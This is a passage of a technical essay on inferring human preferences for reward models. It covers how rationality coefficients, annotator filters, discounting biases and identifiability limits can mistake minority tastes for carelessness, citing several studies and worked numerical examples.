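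The larger problem is that a β fitted over a shared reward measures rationality only if the groups do share that reward. Liu, Lu and Sun do not compare their model with one that gives each group its own reward. Their experiments with language models test the use of confidence intervals, for example to choose an answer whose reward is high even on a pessimistic estimate. Choosing this way usually worked better than choosing by the estimate alone, but the experiments do not show that group-level βs produce a better reward model than a single β.

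### A careful minority with different tastes

In a simple example, a majority group and a minority group of annotators are equally careful. Every pair they judge has a reward gap of 2, and every annotator's true β is 1, so each picks the answer they prefer 88% of the time. On some questions the minority has the opposite preference, for example liking a formal reply where the majority likes a casual one.

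Suppose a developer holds the reward at the majority's values and fits a β for the minority. If the groups have opposite tastes on a third of the questions, minority members pick the majority's preferred answer 88% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 12% of the time on the rest, for an average of 63%. Solving σ(2β) = 0.63 gives a fitted β of about 0.26.

| Share of questions with opposite tastes | How often the minority picks the majority's preferred answer | Minority's fitted β |
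|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 1 |
| One third | 63% | 0.26 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| Two thirds | 37% | −0.26 |

Everyone in the table is equally rational. At a β of 0.26, the developer would need about 15 comparisons from the minority to learn as much about two replies with similar rewards as from one majority comparison. At 0, the minority has no influence, even on the half of the questions where it agrees with everyone else. At −0.26, a model that allows negative values, such as TriTrust-PBRL, inverts the minority's choices, so each choice of a formal reply counts as evidence that a casual one is better.

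Much smaller differences in taste could account for the coefficients from PRISM. In the same set-up, a group with opposite tastes on 1% of questions would get a β about 0.035 below 1, which matches the coefficient for religion "other". If the reward followed American tastes, and people elsewhere had the opposite taste on 4% of questions, their β would be lower than the Americans' by the proportion that Liu, Lu and Sun's coefficient implies. This doesn't prove that taste is the explanation, since older annotators, for example, may simply read more carefully. But people from 75 countries who talked to chatbots about whatever they liked could plausibly have opposite tastes on a few percent of questions.

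A developer normally fits the rewards and the βs together, so the minority has some influence on the reward, but giving it a separate β reduces that influence. Suppose the minority supplies a fifth of the comparisons and the groups have opposite tastes on a third of the questions. If everybody has a β of 1, the fitted reward gap on the contested questions is 1.0 in the majority's favour. If the minority gets its own β, the fitted value of that β is about 0.36, and the gap grows to 1.6.

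The true average gap is 1.2, since four fifths of the annotators have a gap of 2 in one direction and the other fifth have the same gap in the opposite direction. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the average is the natural target when one model has to serve people with different rewards, because any other weighting counts some people more than others and so needs a strong justification. A model with a single β misses the true average in the minority's favour, while the supposedly more refined model with a separate β for each group misses it by twice as much, in the majority's favour.

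### Telling dissent from carelessness

The pattern of answers can show whether a minority with an overall rate of 63% is careless or careful with different tastes, which the rate alone cannot. Careless members, with a β of 0.26, would pick the majority's preferred answer about 63% of the time on every question, and two of them judging the same pair would agree only 53% of the time. Careful members with different tastes would pick the majority's preferred answer 88% of the time on most questions and 12% of the time on a recognisable third of them. Two of these members would agree 79% of the time on every question, as often as two members of the majority do.

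A developer can check whether a group's low β reflects noise or different preferences if several members of each group have judged the same pairs. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them will rarely have judged the same pair. Without shared pairs, the developer can fit two models to part of the data, one with a separate β for the group and one with a separate reward, and see which better predicts the group's remaining choices. If the group's members are merely careless, a separate reward will improve the predictions little. But the model needs enough data to learn that reward, so a lack of improvement is only weak evidence of carelessness when the group is small.

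Low agreement within a group doesn't prove carelessness either. Suppose half the people whose religion is "other" prefer formal replies and half prefer casual ones. They will disagree about half the time on those questions, even though each has a firm opinion. Raj's results suggest that this is common, since demographic categories explained so little of how PRISM's raters differed. Asking each person the same question twice would help, because it compares their answer with their own earlier one rather than with other people's.

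All these checks depend on records of who gave which answer. Shirali and colleagues show that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons when people have different rewards. They also found that a developer can make a partial correction knowing only that certain pairs of comparisons came from the same person.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model of annotators designed to distinguish dissent from carelessness. It uses labels, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", rather than comparisons. It builds on MACE, a widely used model from 2013 that assumes each item has one correct label. In MACE, an annotator either gives that label or "spams", which means answering from some habit of their own. The model estimates each annotator's competence as the probability that they are not spamming. NUTMEG instead allows each group its own correct label for each item,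 and counts annotators as competent if they reliably give their group's label.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority, with 500 items and five labels per item. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly differed. As that share rose, MACE and four other standard methods kept recovering the majority's labels but recovered fewer and fewer of the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its estimates of annotator competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. They conclude that people using a standard model may mistake good annotators who disagree for poor ones.

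NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. In a simulation where the groups differed on a fifth of the items, it identified the minority's labels with 92% accuracy from five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of annotators. When the minority made up 10%, NUTMEG needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy, because many items had few or no minority labels. Ivey and colleagues advise making sure each group labels enough items, rather than just collecting more labels overall.

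On real data, the results were mixed. The researchers trained classifiers on people's ratings of politeness and offensiveness, using age, race, gender and education to define the groups. For politeness, the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the difference was not significant. People disagreed, for example, about whether an encouraging remark with a swear word in it was offensive, and the researchers concluded that this disagreement did not follow demographic lines. NUTMEG assumes that all competent members of a group would give the same label, so it can still treat a dissenter within the group as a spammer.

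### Filters that remove dissenters

Many developers simply delete unreliable annotators' answers. This is the same as giving those annotators a β of zero, and if the filter measures agreement, it also risks treating different preferences as unreliability. In three of the datasets that *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews, for instance, the creators excluded annotators whose judgements of arguments were inconsistent with other annotators' judgements.

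Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured what such filters do. They needed datasets that included answers from spammers already identified by other means, such as attention checks, and only two of the 22 they considered qualified. In one, 123 people, including 19 known spammers, judged whether 350 items were harmful. In the other, 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered 16 questions about their experience of the work, and 40 of them were known spammers. The second dataset is a particularly clear test because a worker who dislikes a job that most others like has not made a mistake.

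The researchers ranked the annotators with three common methods and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The methods were MACE, the CrowdTruth framework, and Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people agree beyond chance. On the harm ratings, MACE and Cohen's kappa did best when they removed only the lowest 2 to 4%. On the survey, no method sorted spammers from genuine workers more accurately than removing nobody. Once the researchers removed more than about 5% of annotators, every method moved the average answer away from the true average of the genuine annotators. The methods also tended to reduce the variety of opinion in the data, CrowdTruth most of all.

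The methods failed partly because they assume that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers answered much like everybody else, and those who stood out were unusually repetitive. Somebody who answers "no" to everything, in a dataset where "no" is the most common answer, agrees with the majority quite often. A filter based on agreement will keep that person and may remove a thoughtful person with unusual views. In tests with artificial spammers, all three methods were good at detecting those who answered at random, but on the survey data none reliably caught those who always gave the most common answer.

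This result only partly applies to the comparisons that reward models learn from. If a program shuffles the order of the two answers, somebody who always clicks on the left one will agree with the reward about half the time and get a β near zero, as they should. But somebody who disagrees with the reward after careful thought will still get a low β. It is also somewhat uncertain who the spammers were, because Fleisig and colleagues had to rely on the original researchers' checks, which may have misjudged some people.

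Filters can remove minority views from text as well as from ratings. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One described quality filters that deleted African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it was not standard English. Another said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. Interviewees also described pressure from peer reviewers, who may ask for agreement scores and treat low ones as a sign of bad data. This gives researchers who study contested questions a reason to remove annotators who disagree with the majority.

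*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that much of the field treats annotators as "noisy sensors" whose differences a developer should remove. It argues that this mistakes different views for error. In research it cites, 42% of experiments dropped demographic categories with few members before the analysis. In another study it cites, changing who sat on a simulated jury of annotators changed 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

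These are good reasons to distrust agreement as a measure of quality, but developers still have reason to exclude some answers, since between 15 and 19% of the annotators in Fleisig and colleagues' two datasets were spammers. They recommend adding evidence that does not depend on agreement about contested questions, such as how long a person spent on each task and how they did on test questions with known answers. An annotator who says that Paris is the capital of Italy is wrong whatever group they belong to, and a developer can lower that person's β without taking a view on formal replies.

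## Separate systematic biases for persons and populations

A separate β can reduce the weight of a biased person's choices, but it cannot correct the bias. To infer what the commuter with the alarm clock values, a developer needs a planner that includes the temptation to stay in bed. If that temptation is stronger for some people than for others, or stronger on average in one group, the developer may need a separate bias for each person or group, as well as a separate β.

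### A reversal that no β can produce

Most people offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days choose to wait the extra day. When the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, some of the same people take the $100. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives this as an example of a systematic bias.

Suppose Emil takes the $110 in the distant pair and the $100 in the near pair, each 80% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes exponential discounting, where each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1. The difference in value between the $110 and the $100 is then 110γ − 100 for the near pair and γ³⁰(110γ − 100) for the distant pair. These differences have the same sign because γ³⁰ is positive, so a positive β makes the $110 the more likely choice in both pairs or in neither.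 A negative β reverses both preferences, and a β of zero makes every option 50% likely, so no combination of β and γ can reproduce Emil's choices.

Hyperbolic discounting fits people's behaviour better. It divides the value of a reward that arrives after t days by 1 + kt, so value falls steeply at first and slowly later. With k = 0.2, the four options are worth this much to Emil:

| Pair | $100 on the earlier day | $110 on the later day |
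|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 100 | 91.7 |
| In 30 or 31 days | 14.3 | 15.3 |

Anyone with a k above 0.1 prefers the $100 today but the $110 in 31 days, while anyone with a k below 0.1 prefers the $110 both times. A developer could fit a separate kᵢ for each person or group, along with βᵢ.

Even then, people with the same values and the same k can plan differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person with k = 1 who is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 from going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive planner does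 not foresee this change, so they join but never exercise. A sophisticated planner foresees it and does not join. A resolute planner joins and sticks to the plan.

Knowing a person's exact bias may not be enough to recover their values. Skalse and Abate prove this for non-exponential discounting in nearly all tasks of limited length, unless it gives a reward one step away the same weight as exponential discounting does. Whatever the person's rewards are, some other reward function would produce the same behaviour but make a different course of action optimal under exponential discounting.

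In the gym example, a second naive planner might enjoy buying memberships (worth 1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get no later benefit from it. Like the first planner, this person values joining at 1 and exercising at −1 when the time comes, so the two behave identically at every β. If they weighed every step equally, the first would gain 13 by joining and exercising, while the second would do best to join but not exercise. A fitness app that corrected both for hyperbolic discounting would have no basis for urging one to exercise and not the other.

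### Learning the planner from data

People have many biases, and a developer who corrects for the wrong one can badly misjudge what a person wants. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because the work takes longer than expected. A developer who attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and build an assistant that deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

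Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the standard step-by-step calculation of how good each position is, given the positions around it. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each move. If the researchers know a person's rewards, they can adjust the network until its moves match the person's. They can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

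Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's goals and their biases, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. For example, a student who underestimates how much work one paper will take will probably underestimate the next. They concede that this is a strong assumption, since people may have different habits in different areas of life. It also cannot rule out that a person is skilfully pursuing what they hate, since that would produce the same behaviour as skilfully pursuing what they love.

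The researchers tried two ways to rule this out. In one, they knew the person's rewards on some tasks, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards on the rest. In the other, they knew no rewards but assumed the person was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

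They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares held rewards or penalties and any step could slip sideways. One type planned perfectly. The others were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a person who saw only nearby rewards, one who overestimated the chance that a step would go as intended, and one who underestimated it. Each of the six types also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula.

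Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrations, with known rewards for 7,000 of them in the first version. The scores below give the reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible. The last two columns average the published scores for each half of the twelve simulated people.

| Method | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
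| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Learned planner, person assumed near-optimal | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann formula | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Exact calculation for an unbiased person | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |

Among the four methods that use the network, those that learned the planner did better than those that assumed one. The gain was largest for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the version that learned the planner from known rewards scored about 99% and the version that assumed a Boltzmann planner scored about 76%.

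Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For the perfect planner, the exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learned planners. It also beat them for all five biased people without noise, even though it wrongly assumed that these people had no bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that this assumption can do well in this task because somebody who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even by a roundabout route. With noisy people, the exact calculation did far worse than the learned planners. Their conclusion therefore depends on an easy task, error-free behaviour and the neural networks of 2019.

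The same experiments produced a more worrying result. When the researchers fitted the planner and rewards together without first imitating a perfect planner, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet in new grids, this version predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that kept the imitation step. Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore have given a developer nearly worthless rewards.

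Shah and colleagues called for a middle ground between a fully flexible planner and a fixed bias. One option is to specify a psychological model of the bias and fit only its parameters. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) did this for attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, and used the method to infer what simulated drivers attended to in real traffic scenes.

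*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to limited foresight, using data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The model combines several planners that share one reward but look different numbers of steps ahead, in proportions that depend on the situation. It correctly predicted 64.7% of moves at the crossing and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard model with unlimited foresight. A program that copied people's moves without learning a reward was more accurate than both, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

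These data give weaker evidence that foresight is a personal trait. At the crossing, anxious people's planning depth varied less with the situation, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for people's scores. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when a car was close, but this measure differed considerably each time the researchers retrained the model. A developer would need a steadier estimate before using it to treat two drivers' values differently.

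### One planner for a whole group

Few people will supply 8,000 demonstrations, so a developer could instead pool demonstrations from a group, modeling each member as having their own rewards but the same planner. Volunteers could act out assigned rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues had their participants do, and the developer could use the planner learned from them for the rest of the group. This would require assuming that different people plan alike, instead of that one person plans alike in similar tasks.

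Some members of a group will not fit the group's bias model. Suppose the group's planner has a discount rate k of 0.2, but one member, Farah, has a k of 0.02. If Farah chooses one thing today over another tomorrow, she values the later thing at most 1.02 times as much as the earlier one. A developer who uses the group's k can infer only that she values it at most 1.2 times as much, and may wrongly conclude that she gave in to temptation. More data about Farah would help, because the developer could move the estimate of her k away from the group's, as in partial pooling.

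More data would not necessarily distinguish a group's shared values from its shared biases. Shah and colleagues randomly generated the rewards for each grid in their experiments, so anything constant across grids probably came from the planner. Members of a real group do not have randomly generated values. If they all save little, they may share a short-sighted planner or a conviction that money is for helping relatives now. Either would be constant across members, so fitting one planner to the whole group could misclassify the conviction as a bias.

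Shah and colleagues left a related idea, learning a prior over planners, to future work. The prior would describe how people tend to plan and give the developer a starting point for each new person. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, reverse the arrangement, with one reward for everybody and a separate discount factor γᵢ for each person. One of their examples is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others do. Under the model, the doctors all want the same outcome but differ in how heavily they weigh the near future.

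In three small simulated tasks, each with three demonstrators, Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Only the true combination was compatible with any reward function. With only two demonstrators in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors was compatible with some reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. Their practical algorithms ranked the demonstrators correctly from most to least short-sighted but did not recover the exact discount factors.

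Differences between people can therefore reveal their biases, provided they all want the same thing. Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case where rewards differ as well. They also use exponential discounting, so giving Emil his own γ would not reproduce his reversal.

### A separate deviation for each person

Beliaev and Pedarsani do not name a particular bias. In their method, IRLEED (short for inverse reinforcement learning by estimating expertise of demonstrators), there is a common reward r, and person i acts on r + εᵢ, where εᵢ is that person's own deviation. Each person also has a βᵢ, which Beliaev and Pedarsani call precision. The method is for sequences of actions, but for a single choice between two options it comes to this:

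P(i picks A over B) = σ(βᵢ(Δ + δᵢ))

Here Δ is the gap between A and B in the common reward, and δᵢ = εᵢ(A) − εᵢ(B) is how much person i's gap differs from Δ. Fitting adjusts each εᵢ to match person i's behaviour and adjusts r to match everyone's, with more weight on people with a high βᵢ.

Cleo picks the blunt answer over the gentle one 27% of the time. If the common reward favours bluntness by 1 and her β is 1, her deviation δ must be −2, since σ(1 − 2) is 27%. One interpretation is that blunt answers are better for Cleo by 1 unit and she underestimates them by 2. The other is that gentle answers are better for her by 1 unit and she judges them correctly. The formula, the data and the fitted numbers are the same in both cases, but a chatbot built on the first interpretation would give Cleo the blunt answers she usually avoids.

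Beliaev and Pedarsani mostly adopt the first interpretation. They describe εᵢ as a bias and small deviations as accuracy, and they aim to recover the "ground truth" reward. But they say their penalty on large deviations represents an assumption that each person's reward differs slightly from the common one, which could equally describe people with slightly different tastes.

The method needs such a penalty because only the sum r + εᵢ affects behaviour. Raising the common reward for an option by 1 and lowering everybody's deviation for it by 1 changes no prediction. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that other rewards therefore fit as well as the true one, and that they cannot guarantee finding the true one. They also warn that, without a penalty, the method could learn a common reward of zero and explain all behaviour through the deviations.

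The penalty selects one common reward, but that reward may not be correct for anybody. With β fixed at 1, Ana's choices imply a gap of 2.9 in favour of bluntness, Ben's a gap of 0.2 and Cleo's a gap of −1. A light penalty on the squared deviations sets the common gap at their average, 0.7. If the developer hired three more people like Cleo, the average would fall to −0.1, and the common reward would favour gentle answers. Ana's liking for bluntness would then be further from the supposed truth than Cleo's dislike of it, although neither one's preferences had changed.

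IRLEED performed well in tests where a true reward existed. On simulated grids with five demonstrators, it did 30.3% better on average than standard inverse reinforcement learning. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Beliaev and Pedarsani trained it on demonstrators who were both noisy and biased. The trained program scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for the same algorithm without the separate terms.

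They also combined a trained program's play in two Atari games with recordings of skilled human players, and IRLEED beat that algorithm by 17%. But the recordings differed from the simulator in colour and timing, so some of what IRLEED corrected was this mismatch rather than the players' judgement.

In the grid simulations, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each person's deviation at random around zero, so the deviations tended to cancel out. A bias that all the demonstrators share, such as overweighting the present, will instead end up in the common reward, because the model can fit it without individual deviations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also deals with several imperfect demonstrators, but it keeps a set of feasible rewards instead of choosing the most likely one, which at least shows the uncertainty about the common reward.

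### Separate rewards and no separate bias

A developer can avoid deciding who deviates from the truth by giving each group its own reward. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with 190 White and 110 Latino participants in the United States. Each participant played a one-minute round of a cooking game beside another chef, who was really a computer program. A soup needed three onions. The participant's onions were close to the stove, but the other chef had to walk much further and called for help along the way. Participants could leave an onion for the other chef on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left them less time to cook.

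White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for every soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. Individual differences within each group were larger than this gap. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that race, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

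The researchers then ran inverse reinforcement learning separately on each group's play. The learned value of the other chef having the resource was 0.08 for the White group and 0.27 for the Latino group, on a scale where having it oneself is worth 1. When the researchers rearranged the onions and counters, the program trained on Latino participants still assigned a higher value to sharing in all six new layouts.

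Oliveira and colleagues used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which belongs to the same family as the Boltzmann model. They applied the same version to both groups, with no separate β and no term for a systematic bias. They therefore assumed that the two groups were equally good at turning their values into moves, and had to attribute any difference in play to a difference in values.

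A difference in attention would look the same. Suppose both groups cared equally about the other chef, but White participants noticed only seven calls for help for every twelve that Latino participants noticed. If people shared only when they noticed a call, this alone would produce the gap between 0.14 and 0.24. The study offers no evidence that this happened, but its method could not have detected it. Before playing, participants had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, but Oliveira and colleagues do not list using the bridge among these skills. They also did not measure what participants believed about the other chef.

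Later rounds also suggest that a single round is weak evidence of a lasting value. In the second round, participants swapped sides, and half of them received onions from the computer-controlled chef. In the third round, those participants shared about twice as many onions as they had in the first, while the others' sharing barely changed. The participants who received help may have come to care more about the other chef, felt obliged to return a favour, or simply learned what the bridge was for. The difference between the White and Latino groups was statistically significant only in the first round, which supplied the training data.

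Gender complicates the comparison too. Men made up 48% of the Latino group and 22% of the White group, and men shared more. The earlier version reports that the effect of gender was twice the size of the cultural effect, and that the cultural difference remained after controlling for gender. But the researchers trained the programs on each group's play without adjusting for gender, so the "Latino" reward partly reflects that group's larger share of men.

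Even so, separate rewards are easier to defend here than a common reward with deviations. Neither keeping onions nor giving them away is obviously a mistake. If a developer averaged the learned values over all 300 participants, the reward for the other chef having an onion would be about 0.15. White participants would then undervalue it by 0.07 and Latino participants would overvalue it by 0.12. The Latino group would appear more biased mainly because it was smaller.

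A second task could help show whether the programs had learned values or habits specific to the game. The 2025 version adds a simulated problem in which a program with a regular income decides whether to give money to a poorer one. The researchers transferred the learned values by hand, treating onions as one kind of resource, and the program with the Latino group's values gave more often. If the original gap between the groups came from how people noticed calls or used the bridge, there is little reason to expect a similar gap among human donors. Oliveira and colleagues propose comparing the two groups' actual donations, but have so far tested only programs.

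## What choices cannot settle when preferences and biases both vary

Oliveira and colleagues could not tell whether one group of players cared more about the other chef or just noticed more of the calls for help, and more rounds of the same game would not have settled it. When rewards and biases can both differ between groups, some quantities are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine them.

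### Only the product of β and reward affects choices

The Boltzmann formula can be rearranged as follows:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which a developer can measure as precisely as they like with enough answers. But β and the reward gap appear only as a product, so the log-odds do not determine either one separately.

Suppose two groups, X and Y, compare short answers with long ones, and answers that cite sources with answers that don't. The table gives X's log-odds and three possible results for Y, with the matching percentages.

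| Group | Short over long | Sourced over unsourced |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (73%) | 2 (88%) |
| Y, if proportional to X | 0.5 (62%) | 1 (73%) |
| Y, if lopsided | 0.5 (62%) | 2 (88%) |
| Y, if reversed | −1 (27%) | −2 (12%) |

If Y's log-odds are always half of X's, Y may have the same values as X but be half as consistent (half the β), or may be just as consistent but care half as much about both features. Any other combination with the same product of β and rewards fits equally well, such as a β twice X's and rewards a quarter the size.

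If each group has one β for both questions and Y's log-odds are not proportional to X's, the groups' preferences must differ. X's rewards would need a β of 0.5 to produce Y's first log-odds and a β of 1 to produce the second. But the choices don't determine the scale of Y's rewards. If the βs are equal, Y cares half as much as X about brevity. If Y's β is half of X's, Y cares as much as X about brevity and twice as much about sources.

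If Y's log-odds are the reverse of X's, Y either wants the opposite of what X wants or wants the same things and reliably picks the wrong option.

Researchers usually fix the scale of rewards by convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which fits one reward for everybody and a β for each crowdworker, rescales the rewards to a standard size after each round of fitting. Liu, Lu and Sun's fixed baseline serves a similar purpose. Such conventions are harmless when everyone shares the same rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which covers models personalised to their users, requires the weights in a reward to sum to one. That is harmless for a single user, but a developer who applies it to several users and then compares their βs has assumed that they all care the same amount in total.

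Different conventions give different answers for X and the lopsided Y. If each group's two reward gaps must sum to one, X's β is 3 and Y's is 2.5. If each group's larger gap must equal one, both βs are 2. If the gap for brevity must equal one, X's β is 1 and Y's is 0.5. So Y is slightly less consistent than X, equally consistent or half as consistent, depending only on the convention. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) states that a claim about the right β is vacuous until somebody fixes the scale of the rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in competitive games, where a researcher who assumes the wrong β will infer rewards of the wrong size.

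### Weighing one group against another

The scale of Y's rewards matters when one chatbot has to serve both groups and they want different things. A developer who serves only Y can ignore it, because halving all of Y's rewards leaves their order unchanged and the same answers remain the best.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two possible answers. 90% of users prefer the second answer by 0.5 units. The other 10% find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5 units. The first answer is better by 0.6 units on average, although most people choose the second.

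This calculation takes the units as comparable between people. Suppose a developer has only the choices, and the offended users are in fact three times as consistent as everyone else. Their choices then imply a gap of 3.5 units instead of 10.5, and the second answer is better on average, by 0.1. Every user makes the same choices with the same probabilities in both cases. (The developer would also struggle to measure these log-odds, since an offended user would pick the offensive answer only about once in 36,000 comparisons.)

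### Any reward can fit any behaviour

So far, the developer has at least known that people follow the Boltzmann formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer could infer without knowing anything about the planner, the process that turns a person's reward into behaviour. They assumed the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that a lack of data would not limit the inference. The observer has to split this behaviour into a reward and a planner.

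When preferences and biases can both vary, any reward is consistent with a person's choices, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs whatever the person does. An observer could equally well conclude that a commuter who keeps pressing the snooze button loves sleep, running or alarm clocks. A machine acting on the inferred reward therefore has no protection against serious error. Whatever it does, some reward consistent with everything the person did would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

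Most of these explanations are absurd, and scientists normally deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. No explanation can be much shorter than the behaviour itself, because anyone who has the planner and the reward can run one on the other and get the behaviour. At least three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

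- The commuter wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever they wanted.
- The commuter wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and plans perfectly.
- The commuter wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment, and always picks the worst option.

A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three. A sensible explanation, in which the commuter values the run but overweights the present, is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove it. Part of their argument is that people from different cultures, and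 even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational, so a sensible explanation must contain information that is missing from the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who favours simple explanations still cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The sensible explanation of a commuter who runs is that they like running and their planner pursues what they want. The observer can reverse both parts, so that the commuter hates running and has a planner that pursues the opposite of what they want. This predicts the same behaviour, and the program that describes it is barely longer. In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe that she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe that his cards are better.

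These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward are short to write, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the result would still hold if a program's running time were counted as well as its length.

Because people can judge one another's aims and often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as an error. Behaviour alone cannot supply these premises. A weak assumption, such as that people usually get more of what they want than they would by chance, rules out the commuter who wants nothing, the commuter who always picks the worst option, and the reversed explanation. It does not rule out the commuter who wants to do exactly what they do, since that commuter always gets what they want. Ruling that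 out requires also assuming that people sometimes make mistakes. Neither assumption settles whether Y is half as consistent as X or cares half as much. Armstrong and Mindermann treat changes of scale as unproblematic because rescaling does not alter the order of a person's preferences. That is correct for one person, but a developer weighing several people against each other also needs the scale.

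Their first result also applies to groups. A developer can find a planner that turns X's rewards into any behaviour of Y's, so no record of that behaviour can refute the claim that Y shares X's values and keeps making mistakes. Behaviour can rule out a particular planner, as Emil's change of mind about the $110 ruled out exponential discounting at every β. To reject the claim altogether, a developer must first limit the planners that Y could have, based on something other than Y's choices.

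### The dispute over scale and taste

Economists had already faced the problem of separating β from reward, because they use the same formula to study how people choose routes, fishing sites and refrigerators. They call β "scale" and the weights people put on an option's features "tastes". Several suspected that much of the apparent variety in people's tastes was really variety in scale.

Fiebig and colleagues (2010) introduced the generalized multinomial logit, a model meant to separate differences in scale from differences in taste. In its simpler form, person i's weight on each feature is their scale, βᵢ, multiplied by their taste for that feature. A high βᵢ enlarges all of a person's weights, while a strong taste for one feature enlarges only the weight on that feature. If some people have large weights on every feature and others have small ones, the model treats this as a difference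 in scale.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, concluded that they cannot, because only the product of scale and taste affects choices. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain why weights can be correlated for reasons other than scale. People who respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance also tend to respond strongly to a cheap loan, which makes the two weights rise together. People who dislike borrowing tend to prefer the rebate, which lowers the correlation. Differences in scale would raise it. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.3 cannot tell from the choices how much of it comes from each source.

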